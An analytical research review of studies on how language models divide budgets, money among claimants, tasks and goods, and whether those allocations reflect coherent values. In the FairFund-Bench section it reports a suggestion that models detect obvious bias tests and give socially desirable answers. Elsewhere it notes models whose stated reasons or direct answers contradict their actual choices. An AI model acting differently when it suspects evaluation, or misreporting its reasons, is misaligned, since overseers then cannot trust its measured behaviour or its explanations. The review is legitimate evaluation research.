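where g is the geometric mean of a budget's shares, found by multiplying all K shares together and taking the K-th root. The two example budgets are 0.33 apart. With this measure, doubling housing's share relative to the other categories counts as much as doubling the pension share, which makes it useful for small areas such as migration. The log ratios that Weisz and colleagues used for their poker-chip budgets follow the same idea.

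The main weakness of Aitchison distance is that it can't handle zeros, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually replace a zero with a small number, but the choice of number can change the result a great deal. The distance between a budget of 50, 30 and 20 and one of 60, 40 and 0 is 4.5 if the zero is replaced with 0.1, but 6.4 if it is replaced with 0.01. Total variation distance needs no replacement and is 20 points. Long budget lists make the problem worse, since a zero could mean that the model chose to spend nothing on an item or that it left the item out.

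The table applies the measures to a third budget of 50, 20 and 30, which swaps the second and third categories of the first.

| Measure | 50, 30, 20 and 41.7, 31.7, 26.7 | 50, 30, 20 and 50, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Total variation distance | 8.3 points | 10 points |
| Herfindahl index of each | 0.380 and 0.345 | 0.380 and 0.380 |
| Aitchison distance | 0.33 | 0.57 |

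In both pairs, turning one budget into the other means moving a similar amount of money, but r makes the first pair look identical and the second quite different. For a budget study, total variation distance between area totals is probably the best main measure, with the Herfindahl index to describe concentration. Researchers should also calculate the distance between runs of the same model. If two DeepSeek answers are typically ten points apart, a ten-point distance between DeepSeek and Claude is weak evidence that the models differ.

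### The claim about national origin

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that a model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict how it divides money. Their experiment can't establish this because it included only one Chinese model, DeepSeek. Even if national origin had no effect, DeepSeek would have about a one in four chance of giving any particular area a smaller share than the other three models did. Its low share for gender equality, which they had predicted, is therefore weak evidence of a national difference.

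DeepSeek's similarity to Claude is weak evidence against a difference between Chinese and American models. The American models differ so much from each other that a Chinese model could easily resemble one of them even if the two groups differed on average. More runs of the same four models wouldn't strengthen this evidence. Lin advises researchers who have very few models to describe those models without generalising to others.

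Studies with more models have reached different conclusions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two questionnaires on moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Writing the prompts in Chinese or giving the models a Chinese persona only slightly reduced this tendency. This suggests that a model's country of origin matters less than one might expect, although the two groups could both be closer to Americans and still differ from each other.

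*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found clearer differences. The researchers asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official UN languages and analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. These judgements differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. Models also differed within each country. For example, Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic users, so a single Chinese model would not represent both groups well.

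*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In one study it cites, 96.3% of models fell into the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, a test that places people on an economic and a social axis. This result makes large differences between models from different countries unlikely on that test, but they remain possible on others.

The topic and language may determine whether a difference appears. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) also used DeepSeek as its only Chinese model and compared its moral judgements with those of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek differed most from the others on Mandarin prompts about institutions, which the paper attributes to content moderation. The difference was modest. In random pairings of a DeepSeek rating with another model's rating, the same side would be higher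 about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The 600 DeepSeek ratings provide a lot of evidence about DeepSeek but very little about Chinese models in general.

In an earlier study, Didenko and colleagues found that answers often differed more between languages than between models. A test in only one language may therefore be a poor way to look for differences between Chinese and American models, particularly if it asks about European pensions and hospitals, which aren't especially sensitive subjects in either country.

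A fair test for differences between countries would treat each model as one observation. With three models from each country, even complete separation would give an exact p-value of 0.10. A study would need at least four from each, which would lower the minimum p-value to 0.03. The models should come from different companies, since two versions of DeepSeek would share much of their training. The study should also use prompts in Chinese as well as English and include policy areas where there is a specific reason to expect a difference, such as gender equality or the rights of minorities.

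## Other ways of asking about priorities

If a model gives employment or housing a high priority, the same priority should appear when a researcher asks without using the list of 72 items. Researchers have had language models rate policies, help individual claimants, assign paid work, share out objects and choose local projects. Few of these tasks concern public spending directly, but some of the results can be compared with the Spanish and German budgets, and some with one another.

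### Rating policies by their forecast effects

In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge many descriptions that differ in several features at once, and the researcher estimates how much each feature changes the answers. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) ran such an experiment on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each prompt gave the model a role, such as finance minister, and a proposal: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalisation, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. It then listed forecasts for seven outcomes. The model had to answer with a whole number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

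Each forecast had a lower and a higher value, so there were 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations for each proposal and 640 scenarios in total. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times, for 64,000 answers. Because the experiment included every combination, the scenarios with high unemployment were otherwise identical to those with low unemployment. The average score was 53 in the former and 69 in the latter, and the difference of 16 points is the effect of unemployment. A regression estimates all seven effects together:

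score = a + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>7</sub>x<sub>7</sub> + error,

where each x is 1 if the forecast has its higher value and 0 if it has its lower one.

| Forecast | Lower and higher values | Effect of the higher value (points) | Range across the five proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | lower or higher rate | −15.9 | −13.7 to −17.5 |
| Environmental harm | emissions and pollution fall or rise | −14.5 | −11.5 to −15.9 |
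| Income inequality | Gini coefficient falls or rises by 2 points | −14.3 | −12.5 to −16.3 |
| Financial instability | system stable, or bank stress more likely | −12.7 | −10.0 to −18.1 |
| Public debt | below 60% of GDP, or 90% | −9.0 | −7.8 to −10.4 |
| Inflation | about 2% or 5% | −7.1 | −5.1 to −12.9 |
| Growth | rises by 0.5 or 2 percentage points | +2.9 | −0.5 to +5.5 |

The model seems to have weighed the outcomes more or less separately. The seven effects add up to about 76 points, close to the 73-point gap between the best and worst combinations of forecasts. The statistics are also more careful than those of the budget experiment, because in calculating margins of error Chupilkin treats the 100 answers to one scenario as a group rather than as independent pieces of evidence.

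Chupilkin concludes that the models lean to the left, since unemployment, inequality and environmental harm mattered more than growth, inflation and debt. But the order depends partly on the values in the forecasts. The two growth forecasts were only 1.5 percentage points apart, and both were improvements. The two inequality forecasts were four points apart on the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has it all, and one was an improvement and the other a deterioration. Dividing each effect by the difference between the two forecasts gives 2.0 points of score per percentage point of growth, 2.4 per point of inflation and 3.6 per Gini point. Inequality still has the largest of these three effects, but the gap is much smaller, and a Gini point isn't equivalent to a percentage point of growth.

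The strong effect of unemployment fits the budgets, in which employment received about twice its reference share and slightly more than an even split would give it. This support is useful because Chupilkin's task has no spending list to divide and doesn't describe a country with a youth unemployment crisis. But a model can respond strongly to unemployment without favouring more spending on job programmes, for example if it treats schools or lower taxes as better ways to create jobs. GPT-4o was tested in both experiments and would allow a direct comparison, but Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán's text doesn't give its employment share.

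The evidence that other models share this priority is weaker. Chupilkin tested four more, but only on the fiscal stimulus. High unemployment lowered the score by 36 points for GPT-4o, 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unemployment had the largest effect in every model, while growth and inflation had the two smallest. However, governments adopt stimulus packages largely to create jobs, so a package that leaves unemployment high has failed at its main purpose. Even GPT-4o mini responded most to unemployment only for the stimulus and the tax reform. It responded most to financial instability when it played a central bank governor, and to inequality when it judged trade and regulation.

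As central bank governor, GPT-4o mini also gave inflation more than twice as much weight as in any other role. That is sensible, since controlling inflation is a central bank's job, but it means the model's order of priorities depends on its role, as it may in the budget experiment. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

### Dividing money among people

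A government also has to decide who qualifies for help. In *FairFund-Bench*, Martin Lukk tested how 14 models judge people who ask for money. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, based on patterns in about 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns. Lukk then combined the appeals with names that suggest a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, which gave 600 versions.

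The reason for the person's need also varied between appeals. Someone behind on rent might give no reason, or might have lost a job because of weak sales, quit hoping for something better, or been fired for missing shifts because of drinking. In a fifth version, the person who had been drinking was now sober and in treatment.

The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the same groups. In some groups, the appeals were identical except for the names, which made the comparison between races or genders obvious. In others, the stories also differed, which disguised the comparison. Lukk rotated the stories among the names so that no race or gender had better stories over the whole set.

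The form of the question changed which groups did better, though the differences were tiny. When models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When models ranked claimants side by side, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 places lower than White claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places lower, though the margin of error just includes zero, and Black claimants were level with White claimants. Ranking requires a different kind of answer from rating and also shows the model several claimants at once, so the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the reversal.

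The dollar amounts depended on how obvious the comparison was.

| Result when dividing $10,000 | Race, obvious | Race, disguised | Gender, obvious | Gender, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits by the median model | 100% | 2% | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap between groups | $36 | $121 | $25 | $102 |

Grok 4.20 was the main exception, splitting the money equally in only about a third of the obvious comparisons by race. Some models treated people equally even when the format didn't allow it. The ranking task required a strict order, but models gave tied ranks in 6.8% of the obvious comparisons by race and 13.6% of those by gender. Lukk's software rejected these answers.

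Lukk suggests that the models may recognise an obvious comparison as a test for discrimination and give the socially desirable answer. They may also have learned to split equally because the prompts resemble tests of bias in their training data, without inferring anything about the purpose of the question. Or an equal split may be the correct answer, since a name has no bearing on how much help someone needs. Lukk objects to this last explanation because gaps between groups appear when the comparison is disguised, even though the same principle should still apply. Telling these explanations apart would require a model whose entire training process is public.

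The charitable reading is somewhat stronger than this objection suggests. The evidence of bias is the $121 gap, about 5% of an equal share among four people, rather than the fall from 100% to 2%. The claimants in the disguised comparisons had different stories, which was a good reason to give them different amounts. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because Lukk averaged the size of the gaps regardless of their direction. Any variation in the answers therefore pushes the average above zero, whereas equal splits keep it at exactly zero.

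The reason for a person's need mattered much more than race or gender. On average, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused it, who received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Getting treatment added an average of $795 to the amount for a stigmatised cause, or about $590 without Grok 4.20, which added $3,508. Unlike the differences by race, these effects had the same direction in ratings, rankings and dollar amounts for essentially every model. They also match survey findings on which welfare claimants people consider deserving, though Lukk didn't give the same appeals to people.

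The size of these effects still depended on wording. The standard prompt was to divide the money by "funding priority", with no definition of the term. On a subset of appeals, the typical gap between outside and self-inflicted causes was $165 with this prompt. It rose to $280 when the prompt gave priority to those who would benefit most, and to $381 when it gave priority to the most deserving. The order of the models changed less. The summary of the Spain and Germany prompt includes no such criterion either, so the choice of whether a share should reflect need, merit or cost may have been left to each model.

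Models mostly stopped splitting equally when claimants differed in a single relevant way. When the appeals were worded identically except for the reasons for the need, the median model split equally in only 3% of cases.

The results about causes of need are more relevant to the rules of a welfare system than to its total budget. A minister who asked a model to design unemployment support might get stricter conditions for people who had quit their jobs than for people who had lost them. The share of a budget that goes to employment wouldn't show this, because the spending list doesn't include the reasons people are out of work.

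### Choosing between efficiency and equality

Models may also differ in whether they prefer the largest total benefit or an equal division. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, a model assigns a series of tasks to the twelve residents of a small town, who are played by smaller language models of varying ability. A resident earns a commission for each task, whether or not the work succeeds. The town produces more if the model gives every task to the best workers, but everyone earns an income only if it shares the tasks out.

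The tasks are maths problems and factual questions, arranged in 63 series of 50. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each resident receives. The coefficient here runs from 0 to 1, so a fairness of 1 means that every resident receives the same number. The overall score is based on efficiency multiplied by fairness. The table gives results from the October 2025 preprint for some of the 20 models and for three simple rules.

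| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.491 | 58.7 | 26.8 |
| Grok-4 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
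| Rule: choose among the most efficient workers | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

In the version published in July 2026, Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong default utilitarian orientation, meaning that they favour total output over equality. The models did distribute work much less equally than random choice would. But they were also far less efficient than the rule that favours efficient workers, and random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. GPT-5 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both fairness and efficiency, so its result can't be explained by a preference for one over the other and looks more like poor judgement of the workers.

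The preprint contains evidence for this explanation. Each allocator started with a table of the residents' scores on standard tests, then saw how well the residents worked. GPT-5 and Grok-4 mostly assigned tasks to residents with good initial scores (correlations of 0.80 and 0.88), while DeepSeek-V3 relied less on those scores (0.56) and more on results. An official who trusted credentials could make the same mistake without holding any view about equality.

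The word "default" is also questionable, because models were told to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and were shown both measures after each round. Small changes to the instructions shifted the balance between fairness and efficiency. Promising rewards for equal distribution or threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average among ten models and lowered efficiency by about 6 or 7 points. Moral arguments for fairness had less than half as much effect. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45.

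Some of the fairness figures may be wrong. The preprint gives DeepSeek-V3.1 a fairness of 0.531 in one table and 0.469 in another. These add up to 1, so one of them is probably the Gini coefficient itself.

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a simpler problem with no workers to evaluate. The models had to share objects among people "fairly", and the prompt stated how much each person valued each object. Suppose Ana values each of four identical objects at 10 and Ben values each at 6. Giving Ana all four produces the largest total benefit, 40, but leaves Ben with nothing, while giving them two each produces a total of 32.

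Cookson and colleagues measured efficiency as a percentage of the largest possible total, so the equal division scores 80%. Their main measure of fairness allows a little envy, because objects can't always be divided exactly. For each pair of people, it compares the value that one person puts on their own objects with the value they put on the other's objects after removing one. The score is the largest α, up to 1, for which

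v<sub>i</sub>(own objects) ≥ α × v<sub>i</sub>(the other's objects minus one)

holds for every pair. The equal division scores 100%. Giving everything to Ana scores 0%, since Ben has nothing and would still value three of her objects at 18.

Across the randomly generated problems, the three models achieved 92% to 94% of the possible total benefit but averaged only 35%, 36% and 17% on fairness, with Gemini lowest. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's benefits scored 86% on total benefit and 100% on fairness. Compared with the algorithm, the models gained a few points of total benefit but lost most of the fairness they had been told to aim for. Describing the objects as heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference. But the models were fairer on real problems from a website that helps people divide goods, and more likely to give everyone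 the same number of objects when there were exactly as many objects as people.

This pattern could again be due to ability rather than priorities. Giving each object to whoever values it most only requires finding the highest number, while a fair division requires keeping track of everyone's totals. The prompt also didn't allow any written working. Cookson and colleagues similarly ask whether a model that misses the largest total benefit prefers fairness or can't find the best solution.

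One of their comparisons helps to show whether ability explains the models' answers. They gave the models an exact definition of the fairness measure, once as a way to allocate goods fairly and once as a purely mathematical problem that didn't mention fairness or goods. With the first wording, fairness fell as people's total valuations became more unequal, which means that fairness requires giving up more efficiency. With the second, fairness stayed stable for GPT-4o and Gemini. These two models were evidently capable of fairer allocations than they gave when the prompt described people and goods, so something other than ability was affecting their answers. Claude favoured efficiency with both wordings.

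Questions that supply the possible outcomes avoid much of the ability problem. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, infer a model's view of welfare from a series of comparisons. They assume that it judges an outcome by a power mean of people's benefits,

M<sub>p</sub> = ((u<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + u<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>)/n)<sup>1/p</sup>.

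When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p falls it gives more weight to the people who have least. Suppose two people could receive either 10 and 2 or 5 each. The first outcome has the higher average, but a model with p below about 0.35 would choose the second. Each answer narrows the possible values of p, so the method needs few questions. Becquey and colleagues report that it revealed differences between language models. A similar method could have a model choose between two complete budgets, so that it would not have to produce 72 percentages that add up to 100.

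Knowing what people choose in the same situation also helps in interpreting a model's choice. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, study how well models' choices match human preferences. They mainly used ten small problems from an earlier questionnaire study, according to Cookson and colleagues.

### Choosing projects for voters

Participatory budgeting resembles public spending more than any of these tasks does, but it can reveal less about a model's own priorities because the model is prompted to maximise voters' total benefit. Damle and Faltings gave three open-weight models 24 sets of 10 or 20 local projects, in areas such as the environment, culture, security and education. Each set came with the approvals of about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

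When given the votes, the models made selections that achieved 67% of the benefit of a standard algorithm's selection. The best combination of model and prompt reached 90%, and one selection in five exceeded the budget or broke the required format. In one case, a model stopped after spending $137,000 of its $500,000, while the algorithm spent $481,400. This was plainly an error, but in a budget-allocation task a researcher might have read it as a preference for low spending. A model could also serve voters well and still have strong priorities of its own when it isn't given any votes.

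Damle and Faltings also removed the votes and left only each voter's age, sex and education. The models then achieved 68% of the algorithm's benefit, about the same as with the votes. The researchers take this as a sign that models can infer what a community wants. But the models may have made little use of the votes when they had them. Without votes, a model has to rely on its own assumptions about what people value, so its priorities could affect the result. The prompt still asks it to serve the voters, though.

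Researchers could adapt the task to measure a model's own priorities by removing the voters and asking which projects the town should fund. They could also keep the votes and look for a pattern in the model's errors. If it repeatedly chose environmental projects over security projects that cost the same and had more votes, those errors would suggest that it prioritizes environmental projects.

### Which findings carry over

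The studies conflict most clearly over equality. Both Chupilkin and Cookson et al. tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models rated a stimulus package, higher inequality lowered GPT-4o's score by 16 points and Claude's by 10, while higher growth raised them by only 6 and 3. But when they shared out objects, both models favoured total benefit over a fair division. They may respond to inequality mainly when a prompt names it as a harm, and overlook it when they would have to calculate it. They may also apply different standards to a country's incomes and to a few people's belongings. In either case, one task is not enough to classify these models as egalitarian or utilitarian.

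The benchmark by Shi and colleagues also tested versions of all four models from the budget experiment. Claude concentrated its spending most and distributed work fairly unequally, while Grok spread both more evenly. But GPT-4o, which spread its budget widely, assigned work no more equally than Claude did. There is no strong reason to expect the two results to match, because dividing a budget evenly among programmes isn't the same as treating people equally. Claude's large shares for pensions and health might reach more people than GPT-4o's many small ones.

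| Possible priority | Evidence from different forms of question | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing unemployment | High employment share in budgets; largest average effect in policy ratings | Agree in direction, but spending and outcomes differ |
| Helping people whose need has an outside cause | Same direction in ratings, rankings and dollar amounts | Agree; the budgets have no equivalent |
| Favouring total benefit over equal division | Found when models assign work and share objects | Agree, but limited ability may explain part of both |
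| Reducing inequality | Strong effect in policy ratings; low fairness when sharing objects | Reverse |
| Favouring minority claimants | Small gains in ratings; small losses for some groups in rankings | Reverse |
| Treating races equally | Equal splits in obvious comparisons; small gaps in disguised ones | Changes with how obvious the comparison is |
| Spreading resources evenly | Claude and Grok similar in budgets and work assignment; GPT-4o different | Mixed, and the recipients differ |
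| Housing and pensions | Shares in budgets only | Cannot be compared |
| Migration and integration | Low budget shares; claimants' names suggest race, not migration | Cannot be compared |
| Serving voters' choices | Participatory budgeting only | Cannot be compared, because the prompt sets the goal |

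## Whether an allocation shows what a model values

Even if several kinds of question produced the same ordering, it would take a further argument to show that a model values one area of spending above another. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán treat their most consistent shares as stable preferences, but they don't set out the steps that lead from a share to a preference. The argument would go roughly like this:

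1. The model gives more money to A than to B.
2. It does so consistently.
3. The task itself doesn't produce the difference.
4. The same ordering guides the model's answers in other situations.
5. Therefore, the model gives A priority over B.

"Priority" here means a pattern in a model's behavior, which doesn't require feelings or consciousness. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, takes the same approach. It denies that language models want anything, but argues that training gives them tendencies similar to preferences, which economists can infer from the models' choices.

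By this argument, the models prioritize pensions over housing, because they gave pensions more. The claim that they neglect pensions comes instead from comparing their answers with real budgets, and it assumes that the models estimated the real shares correctly and departed from them. A model that underestimated pensions at 10% of Spain's social budget and proposed 15% would be proposing an increase.

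Claude's Spanish pension share meets the second premise, at least for that one prompt. Showing that the task didn't produce the result is much harder, because an even split over the 72 items would have differed from the real budget in the same direction as the models' allocations did.

Nobody seems to have tested whether these models' ranking of pensions and housing also affects what they do in other tasks. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Value Leakage*. They asked models how much they liked different leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated highly, although a random choice should not depend on the ratings. A researcher could similarly ask a model to choose at random between funding a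 pension supplement and a housing grant, and count how often it picks each one.

*Utility Engineering* has related evidence from open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Larger models more often chose the option that ranked highest in their earlier choices, while a small Llama model did so only 37% of the time.

### Five explanations for the low pension share

The four models gave pensions an average of 15.3% in Spain, where old-age benefits alone make up about 42% of social benefits. At least five explanations fit this result, and they predict different answers to further questions.

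| Explanation | Model's estimate of current pension spending | Proposal after the prompt gives the real budget | Result that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers to fund other areas | Roughly right | Pensions stay low | It also picks the budget with lower pensions when choosing between two complete budgets |
| It doesn't know the real budget | Far too low | Pensions rise sharply | Its proposal resembles its own mistaken estimate in most areas |
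| Its training text gives other areas more prominence | Right or wrong | Hard to predict | Its shares follow how often the training text mentions each area |
| It guesses what a policy expert would say | Roughly right | Pensions stay low if it expects experts to want reform | Its shares change with its role and match its forecast of experts' answers |
| It follows a simple rule for dividing numbers | Unrelated to its proposal | Little change | Its shares stay similar when meaningless labels replace the names of areas |

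The easiest of these tests is to ask the model for an estimate. In a separate conversation, the researcher asks what share of Spain's social spending goes to old-age benefits. If Claude gives the actual share, 42%, and still proposes 26%, ignorance of the figure can't explain the gap. If another model answers 30% and proposes 15%, ignorance could account for about 12 of the 27 percentage points between its proposal and the actual share, and the other 15 would need another explanation.

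A model may also have learned the figure but not use it when filling in a long list. The researcher should repeat the test with the estimate and the proposal in the same conversation. If the pension share rises from 15% to 40% once the model has written down the real figure, it already had the information. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest adding OECD data to the prompt, but this wouldn't distinguish a model that lacks the figures from one that fails to apply them. If a gap between the proposal and the real figure persisted, that would be evidence against missing information as the cause, but the gap could still come from a preference, an imitation of experts or a habit with numbers.

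Cook and colleagues found that the amount a model allocates can depend heavily on the role it is given. They used the dictator game, in which one player offers part of a sum to another and keeps everything if the other refuses, so a selfish player would offer nothing. After reading a description of the game, Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 51% of the money when it played the person making the offer, but recommended offering about 6% when it advised that person. Llama 4 Scout's figures were about 44% and 1%, while Phi 4 stayed near half in both roles.

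An adviser is supposed to serve the client, so low recommendations don't prove that these models are indifferent to fairness. The budget experiment also assigned every model a role, that of an expert, and a model asked to speak for a pensioners' association might give pensions a different share.

To test whether the model follows a simple rule, a researcher could replace the names of all 72 items with codes and leave the layout unchanged, so that the model has only positions and numbers to work with. If the five lines originally labeled as pensions still received about 15%, the names would have had little effect on the original result.

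Several of these explanations could be true at once. A model might underestimate pension spending, predict that experts would favour housing and then round the figures. A topic's prominence in training text would have to affect the allocation through one of the other causes. For example, text that rarely mentions the cost of pensions could leave a model with a poor estimate of it, and text full of complaints about rent could make a model favour housing.

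### Do models follow public debate?

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán prefer the explanation based on training text, and call the models mirrors of public debate. They cite Rozado's finding that chat models lean left on political questionnaires, and reason that a left-leaning model might be expected to give large shares to redistributive areas such as pensions and unemployment benefits. They conclude from the models' small pension shares that a topic's prominence in training text matters at least as much as political orientation.

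This inference is weak because a model that favoured poorer households might well choose housing support over pensions that depend on past contributions. The low pension share is about as consistent with that preference as with the explanation from public debate.

The researchers have no measurements of training text or media coverage, so they can't confirm their explanation. They conclude only that the link to public debate is plausible.

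Migration doesn't fit their explanation well. It is one of the most contested subjects in European politics, and the German prompt mentioned more than two million refugees, yet the models gave it very little money. Perhaps prominence raises a subject's share of the budget only when most of the text about it calls for more spending. That is a different hypothesis, and to test it a researcher would have to count demands for more spending separately from complaints about spending, because a simple count of mentions would combine them.

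A model with public training data would make such a study possible. Cook and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose developer, AllenAI, has released training code, data samples and saved versions from different stages of training. A researcher could give OLMo 2 the budget task and check whether areas mentioned more often in the data receive more money, after allowing for real spending and the number of items in each area. The saved versions could also show whether the shares change as the model is trained on more text. This would test the proposed mechanism, though it wouldn't reveal what Claude or GPT-4o was trained on.

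*Utility Engineering* found that larger models had increasingly similar preferences, even when they came from different developers. The paper also suggests overlapping training text as a likely cause, but it did not measure that effect.

### The reasons that models give

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán counted how often each word appeared in the models' justifications for their budget lines, leaving out common words such as "the" and "of". GPT-4o mostly wrote about amounts of money, typically stating what a given number of billions "ensures", and Grok did the same to a lesser degree. Claude and DeepSeek more often used words such as "support", "programs", "social", "care" and "integration". In the German budgets, only Grok had "refugee" and "ageing" among its most frequent words.

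The researchers conclude that GPT-4o reasons in terms of quantities, while Claude and DeepSeek reason in terms of goals. They also link Claude and DeepSeek's similar budgets to their shared vocabulary.

The prompt may explain much of this difference. It required a dollar amount on every line, and GPT-4o may have repeated that amount in its justification. "Social" and "integration" appear in the names of the spending areas, so a model that restated the heading would use those words often. A better analysis would exclude words that appear in the prompt, then check whether the remaining differences correlate with differences in the shares.

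Even then, the analysis would show only what reasons the models gave, not what caused the numbers. If the models followed the order in the instructions, they wrote each percentage before its justification, so the justification can't have influenced that percentage, only those on later lines.

Cook and colleagues found stated reasons that didn't fit the decisions they accompanied. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% in the dictator game partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That would be a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game the player making the offer loses nothing if the other refuses. Phi 4 may have been repeating what it had learned about a similar experiment.

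They also gave models fictional characters to play, with details such as age, occupation and education. For six of the seven models in the main comparison, the character accounted for no more than 6% of the variation in offers, but it often changed the explanation the model gave. When Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, it offered 45%, with the explanation that this fitted its professional values. Similar splits could therefore come with explanations based on fairness, research or the standards of accountancy.

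Direct questions about values can be equally misleading. *Utility Engineering* reports that models, when asked directly, denied ranking some people's lives above others, although their choices between outcomes implied such a ranking.

A model's stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses about what caused its allocation. If Claude cites a housing shortage to justify the share of the budget it gives to housing, a researcher can remove the shortage from the prompt and see whether the share falls. If it doesn't, the shortage probably wasn't the cause, even if Claude often mentions it.

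### Are models' preferences coherent?

The word "preference" usually implies some consistency across choices. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If a model's choices constantly violated this, its budget shares could hardly reflect an underlying order of priorities.

*Utility Engineering* argues that large models pass this test. The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. They repeated each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ:

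P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)/√(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If x and y have equal average utilities, the probability is 50%, and it rises as x becomes more attractive than y.

The researchers tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices correctly, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to have more coherent preferences.

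Cook and colleagues found a similar regularity in a narrower task. Most of their ten open-weight models offered close to half of the money in the dictator game, and the size of the sum made almost no difference. To describe these choices, they used a formula based on work by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. If p is the share offered, its value to the player is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0).

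The first term is the money the player keeps. The number α measures dislike of keeping more than half, and β measures dislike of giving away more than half. For offers below half, v changes at a rate of 2α − 1 as p increases. A player with α above ½ should therefore offer exactly half, and one with α below ½ should offer nothing. For most of the models, the estimated dislike of unequal splits was stronger than in typical experiments with people.

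However, when Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a foreign-exchange trade with the same basic payoffs, many of the offers moved toward zero. This change may be coherent, since someone might share a gift equally and still refuse to give a bank a discount. But it means the estimated α describes a model in a particular situation and may not apply to the same model in others. Cook and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula could fit almost any behaviour in the dictator game. In a more demanding job-search task, the models' choices were harder to explain with a single consistent preference.

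In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object more directly to *Utility Engineering*. They argue that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that real values should also predict how choices change when an outcome becomes better or worse. For example, a model that prefers A to B, and an improved A to A, should also prefer the improved A to B.

They took 146 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three worse and three better. The original and its variations formed a ladder with seven steps. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether the steps were in the right order and discarded the ladders that failed, which left 100. They then had the model choose between every step and 30 other statements, 20 times each. The model should have chosen each step at least as often as the one below it.

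On average, only 59.5% of these sequences never went down, and the share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently tell which step was better, but their comparisons with something else didn't always reflect this.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of models' values. They also found that scores didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle-sized model did better than the largest. Letting those models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points. But reasoning doesn't reliably help, since it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

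The researchers' main measure is very strict, since one small dip fails an entire sequence. If the seven results were random and all different, only one sequence in 5,040 would be in the right order, so even the lowest score is far above chance. That score may also be partly an artefact of how the researchers scored the model, a version of GLM-4.5. They used its computed probabilities, which would show even tiny dips.

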